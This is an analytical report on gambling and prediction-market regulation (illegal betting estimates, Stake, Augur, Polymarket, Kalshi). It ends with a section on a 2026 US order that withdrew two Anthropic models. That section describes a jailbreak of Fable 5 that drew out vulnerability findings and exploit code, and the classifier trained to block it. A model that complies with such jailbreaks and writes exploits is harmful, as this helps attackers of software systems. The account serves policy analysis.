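The estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

- The Commission's official survey, published in November 2026, found that 1% of adults and 4% of online gamblers had used an illegal site in the past year, according to Halvorsen.
- The International Federation of Horseracing Authorities (IFHA) studied traffic to 301 betting websites. Evans (2026), in *Illegal betting website traffic surges 19-fold in Britain since 2021 says IFHA*, reports that the unlicensed ones had 19.4 visits for every 100 to licensed ones in the first seven months of 2026, up from about one in late 2021.
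- The Betting and Gaming Council, the trade body for licensed gambling companies, publicised a PwC report that put the unlicensed share of visits at 2.5% in 2018–19.
- The same trade body promoted a later study, described in PoliticsHome's *Shock new study reveals 1.5m Brits stake up to £4.3bn*, which estimated that people staked £2.7 billion a year on illegal websites and up to £1.6 billion in underground venues.

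| Who produced or promoted it | What it counts | Unlicensed share |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling Commission | Online gamblers | 4% |
| IFHA | Visits to 301 sites | About 16% |
| PwC, promoted by the trade body | Visits to betting sites | 2.5% |
| Trade body's later study | Online stakes | £2.7bn, with no share given |

The IFHA figure, 19.4 visits out of 119.4, is closer to one in six than to the "one in five" often quoted. British racing receives a levy from licensed bookmakers' profits, so it loses money when bets go elsewhere. The study may also overstate the share, because it covers websites and much licensed gambling happens in apps. If the researchers chose sites that are popular today, they would have missed sites that were busy in 2021 but have since disappeared, which would make the growth look steeper than it was.

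The £2.7 billion is hard to interpret because a customer can stake the same £10 many times in an evening. Licensed online companies had a gross gambling yield of £6.9 billion in 2023–24. If illegal sites kept 5% of the £2.7 billion as stakes, their yield would be £135 million, or about 2% of the combined online market. If survey respondents reported their losses rather than their stakes, the illegal share would be 28%. The trade body benefits from a large estimate because it argues that heavier regulation feeds the illegal market.

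Other groups also have reasons to prefer particular results. Yield Sec, which sells monitoring of illegal markets, published a report with the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, which wants tighter rules. The report's main claim, as given in Journal of Cyber Policy's *GAMSTOP Users and Underage Players Produce Nearly All Revenue*, is that illegal operators' income comes almost entirely from children and from people who had signed up to GamStop, the national scheme that bars them from licensed gambling websites.

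The Gambling Commission has no estimate of how much money players lose on illegal sites. Its *Illegal online gambling* (2025) explains that an error of half a percentage point in the illegal share would change the estimated yield by £34.5 million. The Commission considered multiplying the time people spend on illegal sites by what they typically lose per minute. For 200 million minutes, roughly the level that SBC News (2026) gives for the peak months, losses would be £48 million at the £0.24 a minute that licensed slots earned in March 2025. They would be £224 million at the £1.12 a minute recorded for casino games in 2018–19. The estimate varies almost fivefold depending on which games people play, and the Commission's survey on that question had 117 participants.

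The 4% figure is probably the soundest of these, but it measures the share of people, not revenue. Tupikova (2026) reports this objection in *Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline*. The objection is strong here because people who use illegal sites tend to gamble heavily.

### Do stricter rules push customers offshore?

Licensed companies object to other checks and limits for the same reason they object to financial risk assessments. If they are right, a licence condition could increase harm even when every licensed company obeys it.

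Some of the Commission's own research supports them. A study in October 2026 found that two of the main reasons people turned to illegal sites were that they wanted sites outside GamStop and were wary of data checks, as the trade site gambling.com reported in *Gambling Commission* (2026). Earlier research, covered by SBC News (2025), listed better odds, cryptocurrency payments, unlimited stakes and weak identity or financial checks among the attractions.

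Search data suggest that people look for unlicensed casinos much more to get around GamStop than to avoid financial checks. In August 2025 the three most popular phrases on the Commission's list were all variants of "casinos not on GamStop", which together had about 15,400 searches. "Crypto casino" had 1,220. The phrases about avoiding affordability or financial checks each had too few searches to estimate. The Commission calls these figures indicative only, and they predate its decision to introduce financial risk assessments.

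People who look for a way round GamStop asked to be barred from licensed sites, so loosening the rules to let them back in would defeat the purpose of the scheme. A better response is to act against the illegal sites that advertise to them.

The trend in illegal gambling gives the industry mixed support. *Illegal gambling* (Livesley, 2026) found no sustained growth in the time spent on illegal sites over the 21 months to February 2026. Britain introduced a maximum stake for online slots in April 2025, so if limits drove large numbers of players away, a rise should have appeared in that period. VPNs make this less certain. The Commission already added 30% for hidden traffic, and VPN use jumped in July 2025 when new online safety rules took effect. The IFHA reported a much steeper rise, but it began in 2021, so most of it could predate the Commission's series.

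Licensed companies' online casino yield is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the slot limit drove players away in large numbers. It rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025–26, according to *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026). Online betting yield fell 6.6%, which could reflect players moving to unlicensed sites, but also betting results that favoured customers.

Most users of illegal sites do not seem to have left the licensed market. *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Commission examined bank records with customers' consent and found 3,426 payments to illegal operators. Of the people who had paid illegal sites repeatedly, 91% also used licensed companies, and 45% scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the level that indicates problem gambling (*UKGC Study*, 2026). People who agree to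 share their bank records may not be typical, and the records would not identify a bet paid for in bitcoin. Many customers also do not know whether a site is licensed, so they are not choosing illegal sites to avoid the rules.

A critic writing for PoliticsHome goes further and argues that licensed gambling does more total harm than illegal gambling and is the main route into gambling problems, so the illegal market distracts from the larger problem. The critic could well be right about total harm, since the licensed market is much bigger, but that does not settle whether one more condition on licensed companies would do good.

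For that, what matters is how many customers leave and how much worse off they are. Suppose a condition prevents harm b for each affected customer who stays with a licensed company and causes extra harm e for each one who moves to an illegal site. If d is the fraction who move, the condition reduces total harm when

d < b / (b + e)

If moving does three times as much harm as the condition prevents (e = 3b), the condition still helps as long as fewer than 25% of the affected customers move. If moving does nine times as much, the limit is 10%. Nobody has good estimates of b, e or d for any British condition. Still, the formula shows why the industry's usual evidence, which is only that *some* customers leave, cannot settle whether a condition helps.

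### What trading without the licence is worth

Enforcement against illegal sites increases a regulator's leverage by lowering V0, the value of the business without the licence. Taxes and costly conditions reduce that leverage by lowering V, its value with the licence.

Britain raised its duty on online casino gambling from 21% to 40% in April 2026, and the government accepted that some customers might move to illegal sites, according to The Redditch Standard's *The UK’s Illegal Gambling Problem Is Real*. Suppose a licensed casino site has a yield of £100 million and costs of £45 million, including compliance. The higher duty cuts its annual profit from £34 million to £15 million. An illegal site with costs of £40 million and no duty to pay needed a yield of £74 million to match the old profit, but needs only £55 million to match the new one. If the illegal site could otherwise also make £100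 million, enforcement and customers' distrust now have to reduce its yield by 45%, up from 26%, before the licence becomes more profitable. These figures are invented, apart from the tax rates, and they leave out the risk of prison.

Stake, like TGP's Asian brands, could lose its British site and keep most of its business. If the company were worth £2 billion and its British site £20 million, a 5% chance of losing the site would mean an expected loss of only £1 million.

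Stake's conduct elsewhere suggests that the prospect of a licence can also influence it. *Stake Blocks Ireland After GRAI Talks* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Stake closed its site to Irish users after talks with Ireland's regulator and said it would apply for a licence. A company that hopes to pass a suitability check has a reason to behave well beforehand. A week before the Irish closure, Nigerian regulators had banned Stake across 24 states. According to *Stake Banned Across 24 Nigerian States Over Unpaid Taxes* (Kibue, 2026), it had ignored ten tax notices.

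The Canadian province of Alberta gave offshore gambling sites a deadline to get a local licence or stop serving its residents. Stake joined the regulator's register and planned to launch on 12 October, one day before the deadline (Tupikova, 2026, *Stake Targets 12 October Alberta Launch, a Day Before the Grey-Market Cut-Off*). Such a deadline both raises V and lowers V0. But it can reward companies that built up a customer base before they had permission, at the expense of those that waited.

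*Stake targets regulated markets as LatAm takes centre stage* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes a company that is increasingly turning to licensed markets. Each regulator can threaten more as the company collects licences, because a company that loses one has to explain the loss when it applies for or renews another. In the example above, suppose that losing the British site also created a 20% chance of losing other licensed business worth £800 million. The value at stake would rise from £20 million to £180 million, and avoiding a 5% chance of losing it would be worth £9 million.

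That works only if regulators consider one another's findings. If Stake applies in Ireland, the Irish regulator will have to decide who owns the company, and Curaçao's files would be a good place to start.

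## Augur and Polymarket: betting on smart contracts

Stake has owners and servers, though they are abroad, but some betting software is meant to have no operator at all. Augur, launched in 2018, and Polymarket, launched in 2020, take bets through programs on a blockchain. Both are prediction markets, where customers bet against each other on elections, sport or anything else with a clear result, and their trades set the odds.

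A decentralised service runs through software or many independent parties, so that no single company can stop it. Augur came close to that. Polymarket has always had a company behind it, and that company now owns a federally licensed exchange in the United States.

### How a bet runs without a bookmaker

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. All the network's computers run it in the same way, and it can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Suppose Anna and Ben disagree about whether it will rain in London on 1 June.

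1. Someone creates a market by writing the question, the closing date and the source that will settle it.
2. Anna pays 60 cents for a "yes" share and Ben pays 40 cents for a "no" share. The smart contract holds the dollar.
3. Either of them can sell their share before the result. A price of 60 cents implies that traders put the chance of rain at about 60%.
4. An oracle reports whether it rained. An oracle is any method of getting facts about the outside world into a blockchain.
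5. The contract pays $1 to whoever holds the winning share.

The smart contract holds the stakes, so no bookmaker can refuse to pay. But the contract cannot check Anna's age or where the 60 cents came from.

Regulators can act on some layers of this system much more easily than on others:

| Layer | What it does | Whom a regulator could license, fine or order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | Runs the programs and records the bets | Thousands of computer owners in many countries |
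| Smart contract | Holds stakes and pays winners | Anyone who can change or pause it, if such a person exists |
| Oracle | Reports the result | The company or the token holders who report |
| Website or app | Displays the markets and submits bets | The company that runs it, its host and its domain registrar |
| Money | Gets stakes in and out | Banks, crypto exchanges and stablecoin issuers |

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to stay at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer of USDC, a large stablecoin, can freeze coins at any address, including coins that a smart contract holds.

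### Augur: nobody to order

The Forecast Foundation, a non-profit organisation registered in Estonia, developed Augur and launched it on the Ethereum blockchain in July 2018. Users ran an app on their own computers and bet in ether, Ethereum's own currency, which has no issuer that could freeze it.

Augur's developers kept an emergency switch at launch in case they found a serious bug. A few weeks later they gave it up by transferring it to an address that nobody controls. After that they could not close a market, cancel a bet or return a stake. They could only write a new version and persuade people to move to it, as they did in 2020.

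Augur also had no company to decide who had won. Holders of its REP token reported results and staked tokens on their answers. Anyone who disagreed could stake more on a different answer. In the original design, the stake needed to overturn the current answer was

B = 2A − 3S

where A is the total already staked on all answers and S is the amount already staked on the challenger's answer.

Say a reporter stakes 100 tokens on "yes". A challenger needs 200 to switch the answer to "no". Switching it back then takes 2 × 300 − 3 × 100 = 300 tokens, and switching it to "no" again takes 600. If nobody disputes that, the "no" side has staked 800 tokens and takes the 400 that the "yes" side staked, a return of 50%. The rule makes it increasingly expensive to defend a false answer and pays people to correct one, as long as enough token holders are watching. It also spreads the decision among people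 whom a regulator may not be able to identify.

Within weeks of Augur's launch, users had created markets on whether Donald Trump and other famous people would die by a certain date. Such a market could reward someone for killing the person named. A regulator could order a licensed bookmaker to remove it, but the Forecast Foundation had given up the ability to remove markets from Augur.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar financial contracts, has announced no case against Augur or its developers. In an October 2018 speech, Brian Quintenz, then a CFTC commissioner, suggested that developers could be liable if they could foresee, when they wrote the code, that Americans would use it to break the agency's rules. Under that theory, the CFTC could have punished Augur's developers and might have deterred others, but doing so would not have closed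 any of Augur's markets.

Augur also stayed tiny. A month after launch it had a few dozen users a day. Customers had to install special software, buy ether and pay a network fee for each step. They often waited a week or more for a result, and meanwhile the value of their stake moved with the price of ether. Some people wrote ambiguous questions to trap other bettors.

So Augur is weak evidence that decentralisation prevents regulation. It may have been out of the CFTC's reach, or just too small to bother with. Most of what made it hard to regulate also made it hard to use, because a convenient service usually has someone maintaining a website, answering complaints and arranging payments, and a regulator can hold that person responsible.

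### Polymarket and the 2022 order

Polymarket supplied that convenience through Blockratize, a company based in New York. The company set up the smart contracts and ran a website, and customers bet in USDC, according to Katten's *Facilitator of Smart Contracts Protocol Fined $1.4 Million by CFTC*.

In January 2022 the CFTC (2022) fined Polymarket $1.4 million for running an unregistered market and ordered it to wind down every market that broke the rules. Polymarket settled, and the agency reduced the fine because the company had cooperated, as the law firm Proskauer reports in *CFTC Issues Cease and Desist Order to Binary Options Operator* (2022). Polymarket had offered more than 900 markets, but Blockworks' *CFTC Fines Crypto Betting Service Polymarket $1.4 Million* reports that it had to shut only three.

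Polymarket's smart contracts did not protect the company, because its business still depended on its website. DLA Piper (2022) points out that customers could trade without the site, but the CFTC found that "substantially all" trading went through it. The CFTC had no licence it could threaten to revoke, but it could act because the company, unlike Stake, was within its territory.

#### How well the blocks held

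After the order, Polymarket moved offshore and blocked Americans from betting on its site. Americans regularly found ways round the ban, according to Sweet's Associated Press article *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). This year, for instance, prosecutors indicted a US Army sergeant over bets placed on the international platform about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

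Nobody can say how many Americans did the same, because the VPN that gets a customer past a location block also hides them from anyone trying to count. The public ledger helps a little, since it allowed the Associated Press to report that 50 new accounts had bet heavily on a ceasefire between the US and Iran shortly before Trump announced one. But the ledger doesn't show who owns the accounts, so catching an insider still takes an investigation.

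In November 2024, Polymarket stopped French customers from betting after France's gambling regulator began looking into it. Singapore and Romania had internet providers block the site in 2025. These measures made Polymarket harder to reach, but the smart contracts kept running, and customers could still try the website through a VPN.

### Did decentralisation protect anything?

American cases outside gambling are a better guide to how much protection a service gets from having no operator. Ooki DAO was a crypto trading service whose founders had handed control to the holders of its token, partly in the hope of escaping regulators. The CFTC sued the token holders as a group in 2022 and delivered the court papers through the website's help chat. Nobody defended the case. In June 2023 a federal court imposed a penalty of about $640,000 and ordered the website to close.

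That judgment is a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side. It would also be harder to apply to Augur, because Ooki's token holders voted on how to run the service, while Augur's voted on who had won a bet.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against the US Treasury over its sanctions on the smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that disguises crypto transfers. The court held that the Treasury could not sanction contracts that nobody could alter, because nobody owned them.

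The protection therefore seems to cover only code that nobody can change, and doesn't extend to governing a service or running a website. Polymarket's contracts may qualify for some of it, but the staff, investors, website and marketing that turned them into a large business do not. An AI company that publishes its weights gives up more control than Polymarket did, because Polymarket could still turn customers away.

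### Buying a licence

In July 2025 Polymarket bought QCEX, a small exchange that already had a CFTC licence, for $112 million. Polymarket reopened to Americans at the end of that year. Sweet reports that customers of the US exchange pay in ordinary dollars and have fewer things to bet on, and that the company says it keeps the exchange separate from the international platform.

Polymarket may have returned to the United States to gain ordinary customers and banking. Its US exchange fits this explanation well because it does not use cryptocurrency. Polymarket has also signed deals with Major League Baseball, CNBC and CNN that would be awkward for a business that could not lawfully serve Americans. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed in October 2025 to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket. The combined trading volume of Polymarket and its rival Kalshi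 also rose from $9.75 billion in October 2025 to $26.6 billion by July 2026, with about two-thirds of it on Kalshi.

But Polymarket had also wanted customers in 2022, when Kalshi already had a federal licence. The main change by 2025 was in the regulator. Kalshi had won a court case against the CFTC over election bets, the new administration favoured prediction markets, and federal investigators dropped their inquiries into Polymarket in the same month that it bought QCEX. The licence had become both more valuable and less burdensome, so the case can't show which change mattered more.

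The return is also only partial. The international platform still runs without a US licence and handles most of Polymarket's volume, according to its head of US operations, Dan Lee, so V0 in the earlier inequality remains high. If the CFTC revoked the US licence, Polymarket would lose its lawful access to Americans and probably some partners, but it would keep most of its current trading.

A licence has not guaranteed good controls either. Tupikova (2026), in *WSJ*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a payment processor was rejecting more than 80% of Polymarket's US deposits as fraudulent in February 2026. Fraudsters ran about $10 million through the platform, Polymarket dropped an anti-money-laundering control, and its compliance chief resigned after writing up the problem. Accepting ordinary money brought in these fraudsters, but it also meant that a processor with a reason to stop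 them could refuse deposits, which nobody could have done on Augur.

Polymarket has since hired a new compliance chief and former FBI and Justice Department officials. In November the futures industry's self-regulatory body approved a Polymarket affiliate as a broker, though the affiliate needed a further CFTC approval before it could operate, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Says NFA Approved PM Derivatives as FCM* (2026).

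### Kalshi and the choice of regulator

Kalshi, a New York company, openly operates a CFTC-licensed exchange and argues that this federal licence frees it from needing a gambling licence in each state. In early 2025 it began offering contracts on sports results. Sport made up over 90% of its trades that year and 95% of its revenue, and it advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states", as Proskauer's *Hedge or Bet* notes.

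Nevada's gambling licence and a federal exchange licence come with different requirements. Besides vetting applicants, Nevada decides which games they may offer, bars anyone under 21, keeps a list of excluded people and requires companies to let customers set betting limits, according to a brief filed in Kalshi's dispute with the state and reproduced in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026). Kalshi accepts customers aged 18 and over. An exchange with a federal licence can certify in writing that a new contract is lawful and then start offering it, as the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026) explains.

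Federal licensing also imposes duties, and they are growing. From 29 January 2027, a new rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova (2026) in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. That should help against insider trading, but it is less obviously useful to someone who is losing their rent money.

#### What the courts have to decide

Federal law gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps that trade on exchanges it licenses. A swap is a financial contract whose payment can depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Courts have to decide whether a bet on a football match fits that definition and, if it does, whether federal law displaces the states' gambling laws.

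The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, answered yes to both. According to ElHachem (2026), in *Federal Appeals Court*, it reasoned that a sports result affects sponsors, broadcasters and teams, which is enough of an association. The court also thought that Congress had given the CFTC this authority to replace a patchwork of state rules. That is a serious point, since an exchange matches buyers and sellers from all over the country, which would be difficult under fifty sets of rules.

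Judge Jane Roth dissented, calling Kalshi's products "virtually indistinguishable" from those of online sportsbooks, but she conceded that they fit comfortably within the definition's plain words.

The Ninth Circuit read those words more narrowly, holding that the Super Bowl is an event but who wins it is only an outcome. It also warned that, on Kalshi's reading, ordinary bets with legal sportsbooks could become unlawful swaps, because those bets do not trade on a licensed exchange. The distinction between events and outcomes seems strained, but the warning about sportsbooks is harder to rebut.

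The Sixth Circuit went further in September. It held that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts were swaps, and that the gambling laws of Ohio and Tennessee would still apply if they were. These are the appeals rulings so far:

| Court | Date in 2026 | State | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | 6 April | New Jersey | For Kalshi, 2–1 |
| Ninth Circuit | 28 August | Nevada | For the state |
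| Sixth Circuit | 25 September | Ohio and Tennessee | For the states |
| Fourth Circuit | 17 November | Maryland | For the state, 2–1 |

The Fourth Circuit's decision, reported in *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market* (Raymond, 2026, Reuters), left Kalshi with one win and three losses. All four rulings concern preliminary orders, so none finally settles the law. The Sixth Circuit has since refused to rehear Kalshi's case, and none of its judges asked for a vote on the request (Tupikova, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Denies Kalshi Rehearing in Ohio, Tennessee Cases*).

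#### A regulator that wants the job

The CFTC has sided with Kalshi. It sued Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois in April, and later Utah and Louisiana, to stop them from enforcing their gambling laws against prediction markets. It has also pressed its licensed exchanges to ease their geographic restrictions, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026). One regulator is therefore encouraging business that another considers a crime. In October, a day after the CFTC sued Utah, the state charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies (Vladeck, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026).

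The CFTC is also rewriting its rules. CoinLab's *Kalshi asks Supreme Court to deny New Jersey's petition* (2026) describes an October rule that excludes traditional gambling products from the definition of a swap, and a proposal that would classify event contracts as swaps. Together they seem to respond to the Ninth Circuit's worry about sportsbooks. Courts need not accept an agency's reading of a statute, but Congress gave the CFTC and the securities regulator power to "further define" swaps, so the new rules may carry some weight.

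Kalshi's choice of regulator carries its own risk, because regulators can change their positions. In 2024 the CFTC was in court trying to stop Kalshi from offering bets on elections. Kalshi had argued in an earlier case that Congress did not want sports betting on CFTC-regulated exchanges, and the Ninth Circuit later quoted that argument against it. A future administration could return to the old view, and Kalshi would then depend on a hostile regulator for almost all its revenue.

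The option of choosing another regulator also weakens the states' hold on companies that do have gambling licences. In November 2025 the betting companies FanDuel and DraftKings withdrew from licensing in Nevada rather than drop their plans for prediction markets. Nevada's threat was credible, but the option of federal regulation had made its licence worth less to them. An AI provider could do the same if it were allowed to satisfy a more lenient authority instead of a stricter one.

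On 2 September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take its case (Allyn (2026), in *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*). Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia support the request (Tupikova (2026), in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Kalshi opposes it, arguing that the CFTC's new rules make a review premature. The court has set no date to consider the petition. If it declines, Kalshi will for now keep its protection in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, while Nevada, Ohio, Tennessee and Maryland can demand a gambling licence for the same bets.

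## The June 2026 order that shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Kalshi could look for a friendlier regulator because American law offered it more than one. The AI company Anthropic had no licence, because US law did not require one to sell access to a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless took Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market in a single evening by imposing a new licence requirement. For customers, the effect was the same as a suspension.

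### The order and its reversal

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
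| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| 8 July | Axios reports that OpenAI has the go-ahead for a broad launch |

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could use it to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under the order, nothing in that section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer applied only to what agencies did under the framework and left the Commerce Department's older powers over exports unchanged.

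A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public got Fable 5, which refuses or blocks many hacking-related requests. Only a small group of organisations got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The White House had made an informal request about Mythos earlier in the year. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Anthropic could in theory have ignored it, because the government's only leverage was the threat of a worse relationship.

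The 12 June letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was legally binding. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's report, quotes its central sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, the letter arrived at 5:21pm on a Friday, and Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

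Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees. He also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it. He lifted the remaining controls four days later.

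In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. It also offered officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. These promises read much like licence conditions, except that the two sides negotiated them privately and they bind only one company.

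### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Neither side disputes that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found one for Fable 5. They got the model to point out security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version of events, which David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave in public. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the technique made a "cyber weapon" operable and that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". An unnamed White House official told Politico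 that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5.

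Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence on either side, but it comes from the company with the most to gain. Its first statement also left out the exploit code, which it acknowledged on 30 June. The government, however, has published no technical findings. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

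The two accounts can both be largely true. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind filters, so an official might reasonably have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what a better version of the same technique could release. Anthropic answered that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and had not found any. That is reassuring but doesn't prove that none exists, and the company itself expects someone to find one eventually.

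Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconvenienced customers too.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of American goods, software and technical information. Under these rules, it can send a company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

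The rules also cover some transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Because of this "deemed export" rule, a letter about exports could apply to Anthropic's own engineers.

A customer abroad who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a release of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The rules on deemed exports also leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

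The government has two possible replies:

- The answers themselves may be the export. Rozenshtein notes that the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item.
- Customers can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. Distillation is laborious, though, and so is recovering source code from object code, which the rules tolerate.

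The provisions that Lutnick cited make the fit worse. One concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners everywhere. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology. Four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation this law requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

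The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. That suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover such use, although Congress also passes laws to remove doubt. In 2025, Trump's officials had also rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put some model weights on the control list. The rule would have given the administration a clearer legal basis for controlling those weights, but it would not have reached ordinary customers, who never receive them.

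The order therefore had a weak legal basis for remote customers. It worked anyway because Anthropic obeyed within hours and then negotiated. The Gambling Commission, by contrast, apparently spared Spribe a fine because the law did not allow one. A regulator that seldom expects to face the company in court has much less need to stay within the wording of its powers.

### Compared with a gambling suspension

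| | Gambling Commission suspension | Commerce order |
|---|---|---|
| Published conditions | Licence conditions, codes of practice and a sanctions policy | No published standard for AI models |
| Notice | The company learns that a review has opened, though the suspension can start at once | A letter with less than ninety minutes to comply |
| Evidence | Findings or early enquiries, which the company can answer | Verbal, according to Anthropic |
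| Lesser sanctions | Advice, warnings, new conditions and fines | An informal request |
| Appeal | An independent tribunal | Private talks with the department |
| Reasons | Usually public | Not in the letter, and only partly in later testimony |

The fairest comparison is with BresBet and Bet St George, bookmakers that the Gambling Commission suspended before it had finished investigating them. Acting fast on incomplete evidence is a normal part of licensing, so the speed of Commerce's order was not unusual. The order was also shorter than many suspensions, since Anthropic waited 18 days compared with Spribe's five months.

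The more important difference is that Anthropic had agreed to no rule about how well a model must resist jailbreaks. BresBet had accepted rules on money laundering and customer protection when it took its licence, and the Commission said publicly that it suspected failings on both. Anthropic doubts that any provider can make a model that resists every jailbreak. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, developers could hardly release anything new.

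The government also skipped the middle of the enforcement pyramid. By its own account, it tried persuasion and then went straight to a worldwide block. It could perhaps have given Anthropic a week to fix the problem, or limited the ban to requests about software security. Commerce used intermediate steps only when restoring access, with the list of approved users and the new commitments. The fix took less than three weeks, so a deadline might have produced it while the model stayed online. If Anthropic had flatly refused to act, as Sacks says, a deadline would have looked less promising. The House members asked when officials first raised their concerns and whether the company had a chance to remedy them. Answers to those questions would settle much of this dispute.

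A British gambling company can appeal to a tribunal under the Gambling Act, whereas Anthropic negotiated with the department that had issued the order. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models' output counted as "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court had much less reason to decide the question.

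### The case for speed and the case against the order

Officials defended the order mainly as an emergency measure. Kessler said it reflected the government's own assessment of the risk of spreading the model, and declined to confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, stressed that the department had dealt with its concerns quickly, in two weeks.

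The argument is stronger than the legal basis. If a jailbreak might let thousands of people attack hospitals or banks, waiting for proof could be reckless. A simple condition, with invented numbers, shows when it makes sense to suspend a model first and investigate afterwards:

q × h > c

where

- q is the chance that the jailbreak is dangerous;
- h is the harm per day that it would then cause, beyond what attackers could do with other models;
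- c is the daily cost of the shutdown to customers.

If the shutdown costs $20 million a day and a dangerous jailbreak would cause an extra $1 billion of harm a day, the government should act when q is above 2%. Anthropic's comparison with other models matters because, if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the extra harm h is close to zero and the shutdown is not worth its cost even if a jailbreak is certain.

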